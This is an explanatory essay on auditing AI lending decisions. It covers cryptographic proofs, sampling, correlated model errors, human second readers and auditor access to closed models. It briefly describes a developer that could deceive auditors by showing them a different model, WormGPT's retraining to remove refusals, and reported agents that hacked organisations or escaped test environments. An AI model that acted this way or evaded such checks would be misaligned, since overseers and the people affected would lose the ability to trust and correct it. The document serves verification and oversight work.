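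Neither kind of fingerprint can show that the model chose the text. Suppose a loan officer types "deny" herself, then runs the application and that word through the declared model. The fingerprints will match perfectly, because the model did process exactly that text. Karvonen and colleagues call this proof of "reconstructability" rather than authentic generation. They recommend combining it with Token-DiFR, which checks whether "deny" was the token that the seed should have produced. The bank should record both, and it should seal the seed in advance, as Felten proposed, so that the officer cannot choose it.

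### Proof without disclosure

An owner that will not hand over a model's weights may still be able to prove that it used them. Felten and six co-authors developed this idea further in *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2017), a law review article with the same title as his blog post. Their standard, procedural regularity, requires an operator to apply the same procedure to everyone and not design it to disadvantage a particular person. The operator must fix the rule before it knows who the applicants will be and use that rule every time. Anyone with the rule and the inputs must be able to reproduce the decision, and no interested party may control the random numbers.

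The method extends the sealed number from Felten's airport example to the whole decision. The bank publishes three sealed commitments: A to the model and its rules, B to Lind's file and the seed, and C to the verdict. These alone could contain meaningless data, and nobody would know until a court ordered the bank to open them. The bank therefore adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Here the statement is that running the model and rules in A on the file and seed in B gives the verdict in C. Lind could check the proof without seeing the model's weights, and could check that the bank used the same A for everybody else. A proof can also cover a property of the rule, such as that it would have given the same verdict if the applicant's sex had been different.

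Kroll and colleagues apply this to the American diversity visa lottery, which gives 50,000 immigrants a year the right to live in the United States. The State Department sorts applicants by region, puts each region's applicants in random order and takes names from the top. Programming errors made the lottery for the 2012 fiscal year give wrong results at first. Some applicants suspect that the government picks favourites, and a winner may face reprisals at home from people who think the visa was a reward for helping American agencies. Publishing the code would not let outsiders check the results, because the program took its random numbers from the computer's operating system and nobody could reproduce them. Publishing the list of applicants would also expose the people on it.

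Under the redesign, the department publishes a commitment to its code well before the lottery and another to the applications. It gets the seed partly from a source it does not control, such as a public ceremony or numbers that the applicants supply. It then publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed code, run on the committed applications, gives the announced order. A winner could use this proof to show that she got her visa by luck. The department could still add invented applicants and give their places to people it favoured, which is difficult to prevent. Similarly, a bank's proof does not show that the file it committed to is the one Lind sent. She would have to open the commitment to check.

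A visa lottery requires little computation and a five-variable scoring model even less, but a language model requires far more. Karvonen and colleagues report that one system, zkLLM (2024), needed 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights, and that another needed 2,646 seconds per token in 2025 for a model with 7 billion weights. At the first rate, a text of 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days. A one-word verdict requires only one pass, or 13 minutes, which might be practical for a bank's disputed cases if the bank gave up written reasoning. Early in 2026, Alves and colleagues still estimated that proving one pass through a large model takes minutes to hours, even on special hardware, though they are promoting a rival method.

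EigenAI, Alves and colleagues' platform, uses trusted hardware to check disputed answers. A trusted execution environment is a closed-off part of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, identifying exactly which program it has loaded. The operator runs the model normally, publishes the encrypted request and answer with a signed receipt, and waits a fixed period for objections. If someone objects, a committee of verifiers re-runs the request inside trusted hardware. Several parties hold pieces of the decryption key and release them only to hardware that attests to running the approved program, so the verifiers do not see the applicant's data. The answer stands if two thirds of the committee get the same bytes as the operator; otherwise, the operator loses money it deposited beforehand.

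This takes little extra work unless there is a dispute, but it relies on trust in a chip's manufacturer instead of on mathematics. Alves and colleagues assume that the hardware is sound, that honest verifiers own at least two thirds of the deposited money, and that any key holders who conspire are too few to rebuild the key. They also list an attacker who infers what is inside from the computation's timing.

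None of the exact methods can detect a bug in the approved program itself, such as Anthropic's compiler bug. The committee would run the same program, lose the same token and vote that the answer is correct. A zero-knowledge proof of the faulty program would also be valid. Token-DiFR can do better because the auditor may use a different implementation of the model without the bug and look for differences that rounding cannot explain.

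### How many decisions to re-run

A regulator that wants to know whether a bank always uses the declared model does not have to re-run every decision. If a share q of decisions deviates, and the regulator picks n of them at random, the chance that it finds none of the deviations is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If the deviation rate q is 1 per cent, 299 re-runs give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one deviation, whether the bank makes ten thousand decisions a year or ten million. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, the same chance requires about 3,000 re-runs. If every misrouted request to Sonnet 4 had left a detectable trace, 299 random checks would have had a 91 per cent chance of finding the fault in its first weeks. In the worst hour, 18 checks would have been enough for a 95 per cent chance.

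If each decision takes 3,000 tokens, 299 decisions take about 900,000. Karvonen and colleagues put the price of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens, so the check would cost only a few dollars. The bank should commit to all its records before it learns which decisions the regulator has chosen.

The calculation also assumes that each re-run gives a clear answer. If the test detects only 80 per cent of deviations, the number of re-runs needed rises from 299 to 373. False alarms are a bigger problem. With a threshold that flags 1 per cent of honest decisions, the regulator should expect about three false alarms among 299 decisions, as many as the genuine deviations it is looking for. It would need a stricter threshold or a closer look at each flagged decision. Averaging scores across the whole sample would dilute each bad decision with 99 honest ones. Karvonen and colleagues had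 this problem with a simulated bug that affected 1 per cent of tokens, and solved it by counting only the most extreme scores.

Random sampling is good at finding a widespread fault but will probably miss a single altered file. If an employee changed one decision out of 100,000, a sample of 299 would have about a 0.3% chance of including it. Faults can also cluster, as they did when Anthropic's software kept sending the same customers to the wrong server. A regulator that suspects a problem in one branch or group of applicants should draw a separate sample from it, and Lind should ask for a check of her own decision.

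Even if the regulator reproduces every decision in the sample, the decisions may still be wrong. Kroll and colleagues say that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy. Suppose the bank's model misjudges 6 per cent of applicants. A sample of 299 decisions will then contain about 18 mistakes, and if the bank used the model it declared, the regulator will reproduce all of them.

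## What agreement between runs or between systems proves

A regulator that reproduces all 299 decisions in its sample has good evidence that the bank ran the declared model on the recorded files, but no evidence that the decisions were right. Repeating a case, getting a second decision and re-testing can each support a further conclusion, but only when the results would probably have differed if something had been wrong.

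### A perfect score for approving everyone

A hundred denials in a hundred runs would largely rule out luck in Marta Lind's case, but a system that denies everyone would produce the same result. Han proves that measures of consistency within a single case cannot distinguish such a system from one that is always right. To tell them apart, the auditor needs at least two cases with different correct verdicts.

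Han therefore uses two measures. Outcome reproducibility is his name for current reproducibility, the average share of runs that agree with a case's most common verdict. Verdict differentiation measures how much those most common verdicts vary from case to case:

D_V = −Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ / log L

Here qᵢ is the share of cases whose most common verdict is i, and L is the number of verdicts the system may give. D_V is 0 if every case gets the same verdict and 1 if the cases divide evenly among the verdicts. (For a mixture of decision types, Han calculates it for each type and takes the average.)

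In his fourth study, Han ran 32 of the real credit applications through a language model with 3 billion weights, five times each. The earlier five-variable model had denied 12 of these applicants, referred 10 and approved 10.

| Arrangement | Outcome reproducibility | Verdict differentiation | Most common verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call, temperature zero | 1.000 | 0.000 | 32 approvals |
| Ten agents, temperature zero | 0.981 | 0.804 | 15 denials, 15 referrals, 2 approvals |
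| One call, temperature unset | 0.863 | 0.000 | 32 approvals |
| Ten agents, temperature unset | 0.619 | 0.615 | 19 denials, 13 referrals |
| Fifty agents, temperature unset | 0.744 | 0.213 | 30 denials, 2 referrals |

With one call at zero temperature, the model repeated every verdict and every word of its record. It also approved every applicant, including the 12 people the earlier model had denied. The earlier model made mistakes, so some of the 12 may have deserved a loan, but a system that gives every applicant the same answer is useless to a lender.

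Adding agents changed the verdicts without making them reliable. With the temperature unset, the same model approved all 32 applicants in a single call and denied 30 of them in a chain of fifty agents. A model with 8 billion weights went from 31 approvals to 30 referrals. These models are small, and a bank would presumably notice if it approved everyone, but a regulator could not detect this from the reproducibility score alone.

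High scores on both measures don't prove that a system decides well either. If a lender decided loans by the last digit of the application number, repeat runs would always give the same verdicts, and those verdicts would vary widely across applications.

Consistency is some evidence that an answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which answered each question 50 times per test. The models tended to be right more often on questions they answered more consistently, but the link was weak. When the full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to a graduate-level science question at least 80 per cent of the time, that answer was wrong in 48 per cent of cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent, and its high-agreement answers were wrong 36 per cent of the time. These models are old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes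 on such questions, though a smaller check on three more recent Claude models found similar overconfidence.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Han's second study used the 32 invented cases to look at what happens before the verdict. A chain of ten agents, with no temperature set, decided each case ten times. The agents' reports differed between runs at every stage in all 32 cases, but the final verdict varied in only 25. An auditor who compared only verdicts would have missed the differences in the other seven cases.

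Different wording can express the same reasoning, so Han also tried a looser comparison, which checked only whether the numbers and the recommended actions matched at each stage. A single call to the small model gave matching records in a quarter of the cases, and chains of five or more agents in none. When he compared only the actions, the records matched in 56 per cent of cases for a single call and 3 per cent for five agents. Longer chains have more stages to match, so the drop does not measure how much less stable their reasoning is. The single-call results don't have this problem, and they are still poor. A hundred denials of Lind's application could include some based on her late payment and others based on her income, while her letter gives only one of these reasons.

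Longer chains can also become more consistent because they stop distinguishing between cases. On the invented cases, outcome reproducibility rose from 0.750 with five agents to 0.875 with forty, while verdict differentiation fell from 0.336 to 0.086. The small model at first cleared some of the eight money-laundering cases, but with forty agents it escalated all eight. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, a far more capable model, started with much higher differentiation and lost 68 per cent of it over the same range. The size of these falls is uncertain because the differentiation measure is unstable with so few cases. For one model, Han's estimate nearly doubled when he used three runs per case instead of five.

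### How much a second decision should count

A second system can reveal a mistake that the first would repeat on every run. Its agreement adds less confidence the more often both systems are wrong on the same cases.

Two systems might each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an applicant would repay, wrongly 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of cases and both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent. They agree in 82 per cent of cases, and when they agree, they are right 98.8 per cent of the time (81/82).

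Errors are seldom independent, because the same misleading file can fool both systems. If e is the error rate of each system and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both wrong) = e² + ρe(1 − e)

P(both right) = (1 − e)² + ρe(1 − e)

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the first formula, in a version that allows the two error rates to differ. The correlation has a simple interpretation here. If a loan officer copied the system's verdict in half of all cases, picked without regard to whether it was right, and judged the rest independently, ρ would be exactly 0.5. For 1,000 applications, the formulas give:

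| Correlation of errors | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Accuracy when they agree | Share of the first system's mistakes that the second exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 810 | 10 | 180 | 98.8% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 855 | 55 | 90 | 94.0% | 45% |
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 0 | 90.0% | 0% |

The less independent a second system is of the first, the more often the two agree and the less useful the second is as a check. If a vendor advertises 100 per cent agreement between its system and a checker it calls independent, the two may agree only because the checker is not independent.

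The accuracies in the table also combine approvals with denials, and Lind cares about denials. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 applicants would repay, and that each system misjudges 10 per cent of the good borrowers and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Each system then denies 90 good borrowers and 90 bad ones, so half its denials are mistakes. If the systems' errors are independent, both deny 9 good borrowers and 81 bad ones, so 10 per cent of their shared denials are mistakes. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, both deny about 50 good borrowers and 86 bad ones, so a shared denial of Lind has a 37 per cent chance of being a mistake, even though each system is 90 per cent accurate.

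### Twenty-seven programs for one missile system

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write several programs from one specification, and the computer uses the answer that most of them give. This method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

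Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 finished programs on a million random inputs and checked the results against a program that earlier researchers had tested heavily. Six programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99 per cent of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more should have failed together on about 126 inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

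Many of the shared faults came from subtle errors in geometry. For example, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student checked for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. Separating the students did not prevent this, and in the preliminary analysis every shared fault involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody.

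Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless, and they warned that other applications might behave differently. Some supporters of the method attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing it.

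Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI coding agents from several companies (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). The 48 programs that passed the entry test failed together on 429 inputs out of a million, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. A majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. At the 95th percentile, the number of failures barely fell, from 429 to 419. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested a wider range of 224 programming problems (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, 2026). Voting achieved about 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30 per cent when one model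 had written all the programs.

### Language models that share mistakes

The programs in these experiments had a precise specification and a known right answer, but there is similar evidence for models that judge written cases, as the one at Lind's bank does. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would give 33 per cent. On another set, they did so 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would probably exceed those baselines. A more worrying finding is that accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different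 companies.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate résumés and simulated a job market in which each firm used one of them to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. Even with 20 firms, about a fifth of the applicants got no interview. If the firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. Some of those applicants were no doubt unsuitable, but the simulation shows why Lind may gain little by applying to a second bank whose system makes the same mistakes.

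More opinions help less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, n is 2.2. No number of further models with the same correlation could raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, although independent voters of their quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

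Kohli estimates that a panel of people would be about twice as independent. This may overstate their independence, because the "right" answer was whichever one most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so a mistake most of them shared would count as correct.

Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing a second model from another company made little difference. They tested 15 open models, mostly by reading a true-or-false verdict from each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26. With one way of reading the verdicts, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another it rose slightly. A regulator would probably do better to pick the most accurate second system it can find.

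Gorbett and colleagues also suggest a way to detect some shared mistakes without knowing the truth. An auditor could ask two systems, in separate requests, whether an applicant will repay the loan and whether she will default on it. If both systems say yes to both questions, both must have made a mistake. Gorbett and colleagues tried this test on models' written answers. After they corrected for a tendency to say yes, the test detected between 30 and 78 per cent of the shared errors, depending on the conditions. It cannot detect the error when both systems consistently say that a good borrower will default.

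Shared errors can also distort re-testing. If the tester can check results against known outcomes, a result matching the vendor's 95 per cent supports the claim for applicants like those tested, but not for inputs that would trigger behaviour the test never reached. Some testers save money by using another language model to judge the answers. Kim and colleagues found that this inflates the scores of models weaker than the judge, because the judge marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

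### Second readings by people

A person seems a more independent check than another model. Medicine has long used second readings, and breast screening is one of the best-documented examples. In Norway, two radiologists interpret each mammogram independently and discuss the doubtful ones. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* covers 487,118 examinations that found 3,024 cancers. Only one radiologist had flagged the mammogram in 697 of them (23 per cent). The share varies between programmes. *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography* (Batohi, Rahim and colleagues, 2013) found 8.5 per cent at a London hospital.

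Agreement between the Norwegian radiologists was informative. Among the women called back for more tests, 21 per cent had cancer if both had flagged the mammogram, and 8 per cent if only one had. But both could miss the same tumour. Another 911 women were diagnosed with cancer between screenings, and in 81 per cent of those cases both radiologists had judged the mammogram normal. Some of these tumours were probably not yet visible, in which case a third radiologist would have missed them too.

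The Norwegian readings are useful because each radiologist makes a judgement before learning the other's. A loan officer who sees the system's decision first may just adopt it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and made the first ten correct to build trust, so the figures do not predict error rates in a real clinic, but they show that even experts can fail to give an independent second decision.

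EU Policy Lab (2025) reports an experiment in which banking and human resources professionals from Italy and Germany made lending and hiring decisions with AI advice. They were just as likely to follow the advice whether or not the designers had programmed the system to be fair. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington study of 528 people, in which participants screening job applicants reproduced the racial bias in simulated AI recommendations.

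People do not inevitably defer to AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real consultations, in which doctors who had a chatbot's help wrote notes practically indistinguishable from those of doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong, which matters most for a second reading.

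A bank can keep the officer from copying the system's verdict by hiding it until she has recorded her own. She then has to read the whole file, which removes much of the saving from automation. A bank would therefore probably do this only for disputed denials and a random sample of the rest.

### When the answers differ

If two systems give different verdicts on a case with one right answer, we can tell that at least one of them is wrong without knowing the answer. Agreement never shows for certain whether they are right. Over a set of such cases, the two systems together must make at least as many mistakes as they have disagreements. Han's single call and chain of ten agents disagreed on 16 of the 32 invented cases, so one of them must have been wrong on at least eight.

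A regulator can also use disagreement to choose which decisions to check. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the two systems disagree on 90 of 1,000 applications, and the bank's system is wrong on half of those. It is wrong on only 6 per cent of the 910 on which they agree. In Kohli's experiment, the panel's majority was right 63 per cent of the time when at least one model disagreed, compared with 91 per cent when none did.

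Engineers were already treating disagreement between programs as a warning in the 1980s. Knight and Leveson describe the system that moved the wing flaps on the Airbus A310, which ran two programs and disconnected itself if their outputs stayed too far apart. On Swedish railways, signals turned red if two programs gave different results. Neither system had to identify the faulty program, because it could fall back on something safe. A bank has no equally safe response, since wrong denials and wrong approvals both do harm, but it can hold back the decision letter and pass the file to an officer who has seen neither result.

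Sometimes results disagree because the instructions are ambiguous. Ron and colleagues traced some of their mismatches to an ambiguity in the missile specification about how to compare angles, though Knight and Leveson had regarded that specification as carefully debugged. Lending policies are usually much vaguer. If officers who haven't seen the model's verdicts keep reaching different decisions on two-year-old late payments, the bank's policy may not specify when a late payment stops counting. The bank would have to settle that rule before anyone could say whether Lind's denial was a mistake.

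## How outsiders can be given access to closed models

Most of these checks require Marta Lind's auditor to use the model that denied the loan. If the bank rents the model, the auditor needs permission from both the bank, which holds the prompt, the application and the cutoffs, and the developer, which keeps the weights on its own machines. Even if the bank is willing to open its records, it may have no right to let anyone inspect the model.

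### Why developers keep the weights

Weights are easy to copy, and nobody can recall a copy once it is out. In February 2023 Meta gave its language model LLaMA to outside researchers it had approved, and the full model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, use the case to show how access meant for a few people can become public. Their report comes from a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London.

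Developers have four main worries about giving outsiders access. A competitor that steals the weights gets the trained model without paying for the expensive training. A criminal who has them can retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests, as the makers of WormGPT, a tool for writing malicious software, adapted an open model in 2023. The documents and code around a model contain trade secrets, and in 2025 American prosecutors accused a former Google employee of stealing information about the data centres where the company trains its models. Finally, a model can reveal personal data. Researchers have recovered some of the training text of GPT-2, an early language model, and a bank that trained a model on its customers' files would run the same risk.

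These are good reasons not to hand out copies, but weaker reasons to stop an auditor from using the model, because ordinary customers can already use it. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large-scale automated queries to train its own models on OpenAI's answers. A developer that already sells answers to millions of people adds little to this risk by giving an auditor the same access.

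### What each kind of access allows

Access comes in three kinds. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect or alter the weights and the model's internal activity. Outside-the-box access includes code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

| | Black-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
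|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running | Works only while the service still offers the old version and settings | Works for as long as someone keeps the weights, given the decision record | Supplies the decision record |
| Repeating | Enough for today's system | Also shows the probabilities behind the verdicts | Shows which settings the deployed system uses |
| Second decision | Not needed | Not needed | Supplies the case file and the lending policy |
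| Re-testing | Shows performance on the inputs the auditor thought of | Allows stronger attacks and a search for hidden abilities | Shows how the developer arrived at its claim |

The last column matters more in Lind's case than it may appear to. An auditor who had the weights but not the system prompt would, in effect, be running a different case. With the complete record and ordinary black-box access, an auditor might be able to re-run the decision reasonably well if the old version is still available. A second decision requires only the file, which the bank can provide without asking the developer.

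Hurel and colleagues use a three-level scale from work by Jacob Charnock and others. The lowest level is black-box access with basic documentation, and the highest is white-box access with comprehensive documentation. The middle level, grey-box access, can include logits, system prompts and permission to train the model further. Without logits, Lind's auditor would have to repeat the case 100 times to estimate the 57 per cent chance of a denial to within about 10 points. With them, she could get the exact figure from one request, provided the verdict is the first word the model writes.

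A drawback of the scale is that it bundles documents with model internals. A developer that refuses the highest level to protect its weights may also withhold design documents and training records that would not let anyone copy the model.

### Using a model without receiving a copy

The middle course between publishing a model and keeping it private is usually called structured access, a name the researcher Toby Shevlane gave it in 2022. The developer keeps the weights, and people use the model through an interface that controls what they can do with it. Shevlane mainly wanted to prevent misuse while still allowing safe uses. But an interface designed for customers may not give auditors the access they need.

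In 2023 Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager asked what researchers would want from an interface built for them. Hurel and colleagues list four of the functions that Bucknall and Trager identified: sampling, inspection, fine-tuning and modification. In Lind's case, sampling would mean getting many verdicts on her file, and inspection would mean reading the model's internal activity as it processed her late payment. Fine-tuning is further training, which an auditor might use to check whether the model has abilities it does not normally show. Modification would let her suppress internal features, which is necessary for testing a mechanistic account. Bucknall and Trager also found little clarity about which functions would be most useful, so a developer that wanted to build such an interface would have had no agreed list to work from.

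Interfaces of this kind already exist for open models. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service, runs large open models on its own machines for people who cannot afford the chips. Researchers send it short programs that read or change the activity at a chosen layer, and it returns the results. It has no weights to protect, since anyone may download the models. The developer of a closed model could offer the same functions, but it would have to check what each program sends back, because a program that can read everything inside a model can also copy the model.

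A secure enclave is one answer to that problem. It uses a trusted execution environment, the sealed part of a processor on which EigenAI's verifiers also rely. For Lind's case the procedure might run as follows:

1. The developer publishes a digital fingerprint of the weights and loads them in encrypted form.
2. The auditor loads her test program and the bank's records, also encrypted.
3. The two sides agree on what may leave the enclave, for example one score for each decision.
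4. The chip attests that it has loaded the agreed program, and both sides release their keys.
5. The program runs, and only the agreed results come out.

The auditor never holds the weights, and the developer can't prepare the model for the test cases because it never sees them. Limiting the size of the auditor's report does much to protect the weights. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so a one-megabyte report could leak at most one part in 16,000. That is still enough space for a system prompt or an applicant's file, so the two sides also have to agree on what the report contains. The fingerprint of the audited model has to match that of the model customers use, because otherwise the auditor might examine a better model than the one making the decisions.

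A secure room can protect a closed model without relying on encryption. The auditor signs a confidentiality agreement and works on the developer's premises, on a machine from which she can't take anything away. This suits work that nobody can program in advance, such as following up an odd result. The drawback is that the developer controls the machines she uses.

### The RUSI taskforce's framework

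Hurel and colleagues propose a framework of common rules meant to replace private arrangements. They held three workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluation firms, governments and universities, among others. The framework covers closed frontier models (the most capable ones) and evaluators who are companies or independent researchers, but not open models or regulators.

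Its central piece is a matrix that sets types of access against security risks and rates each pair. A rating of "high" means that the attack would be much harder without that type of access. These are some of the ratings:

| Access | Theft of the model | Manipulation of the model | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
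| Reading internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Seeing the configuration | Not applicable | Low | Medium | Medium |

The ratings come from published research, known incidents and expert opinion, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Even so, the bottom row, configuration, is useful to Lind's auditor. It includes the system prompt, which she needs more than anything else the developer or the bank is withholding, and the matrix rates none of the risks of disclosing configuration as high.

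The framework then lists safeguards for each risk. Some are technical, such as enclaves and logins that expire automatically. Others are procedural, such as vetting evaluators and reviewing their session logs, or contractual, such as a duty to destroy data afterwards. These are sensible protections against theft, but several would hinder reproduction. If the auditor must destroy her data, nobody can later check her work. The framework also proposes a ban on mass logging of outputs to stop evaluators from training copies, but the ban could also cover the few thousand answers she would need to save to detect a later change of model. And a developer that reviews her sessions learns which cases she tests.

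Google supported the project, though the views are the authors' own. Whether or not that support had any influence, the framework discusses the dangers of granting access in much more detail than the dangers of granting too little. It assigns every technical safeguard to the developer, which would therefore build the environment in which outsiders examine its models. It also declines to define "sufficient access", a phrase from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Companies that sign the code promise independent evaluators such access, but each can still interpret the phrase in its own way.

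### Four levels of assurance

An auditor's conclusion depends on how much she had to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that audits of the leading AI companies state this on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels.

They describe level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. Auditors at this level rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. Level 2, the proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, and it covers risks across the whole company. At level 3 auditors assume even less, and at level 4 they can rule out significant deception by the company. Technical and organisational obstacles still prevent audits at levels 3 and 4.

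The levels differ most clearly when a developer is dishonest. Suppose it shows auditors a careful model and serves customers a cheaper one. In a level 1 audit, the auditors could describe the careful model accurately and never discover the other. To catch the deception, they would need evidence that the company could not arrange for them, perhaps from records of computing use, interviews with staff and checks on live traffic. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to staff interviews, training processes and the allocation of computing power, in proportion to the level of the audit. To rule out such deception, auditors would have to know that they had seen every relevant system, and it is hard to see how they could know this about a company with thousands of machines. Brundage and colleagues ask for research and trials to make it possible.

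Their advice on how long a result should last is more immediately practical. A model, its software or its users' behaviour can change within days, so each finding should list the conditions it depends on and expire automatically when any of them no longer holds. Slow-moving matters such as management would get thorough periodic reviews, with an extra review after a new release or a serious incident, and software would monitor the live service continuously. An audit from January would then not apply to the model that rejected Lind in March if the provider had changed it in February.

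These audits examine the developer, so they would not cover Lind's bank. The bank's regulator could learn from them whether the developer keeps old versions of its models and serves the model it names. The bank's prompt, cutoffs and records would need a separate audit.

### The Commission's power to evaluate a model

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* gives the text of the rule, which is part of the EU's AI Act. The Commission may evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, if the information it has already requested is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models. It must state the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusal in its request.

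*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to source code, weights and the machines that host the model, and to everything that the provider's own employees may use. The European Commission can specify how fast the service must respond, so a provider cannot offer an interface too slow for testing. It can also order the provider to switch off any logging that would track the evaluators. The RUSI framework, written for private evaluators, instead recommends logging their sessions to prevent theft. Both approaches make sense, because logging makes theft harder but could also let the provider see the questions and prepare for the next test. An enclave might address both concerns if it recorded how much data left and kept the questions secret from the provider.

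The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work, either through an open call or from its own scientific panel. It has to consider whether they have had contracts with the provider, or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. This safeguard is useful because many people with the right experience have worked for the companies, but it may leave the Commission with few candidates.

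So far the Commission has used milder powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent its first formal questions to providers on 24 August. Some of the questions concerned how much access the companies give outside evaluators, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before they reach the market, so a provider might argue that Article 92 does not cover some of its most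 important models.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies for more details in November. It also describes an open letter that called on EU leaders to ensure full enforcement by following the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The signatories also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare about themselves, because the most demanding duties rest on those declarations. Public accounts of the Commission's enforcement up to early December describe questions and dialogues but no completed evaluation. The Commission is also preparing a workshop for January 2027 on evaluators who work inside a company for an extended period (European Commission, *Call for participants*).

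According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, if an evaluation reveals a serious problem, the Commission can order the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. But Lind cannot start an evaluation, and Article 92 does not cover a bank that only rents the model. At most, the Commission would produce a finding about the model in general that her auditor could use.

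### Researchers with a legal right to data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, entitles vetted researchers to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so that they can study systemic risks. Researchers apply to the regulator in the country where the platform is established. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data safe. A platform may object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but it must then suggest another way of providing the data.

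Article 40 would not help with Lind's loan, because it applies to platforms, not banks, and gives a right to data, not to the use of a model. But it does settle who chooses the researchers, which is a problem for most schemes for access to AI models. A public body decides who is qualified, and the company cannot refuse a critic merely because it expects an unfavorable result. A similar law for automated decisions could let vetted researchers obtain a sample of a bank's decision records and re-run the decisions.

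### Testers who do not ask first

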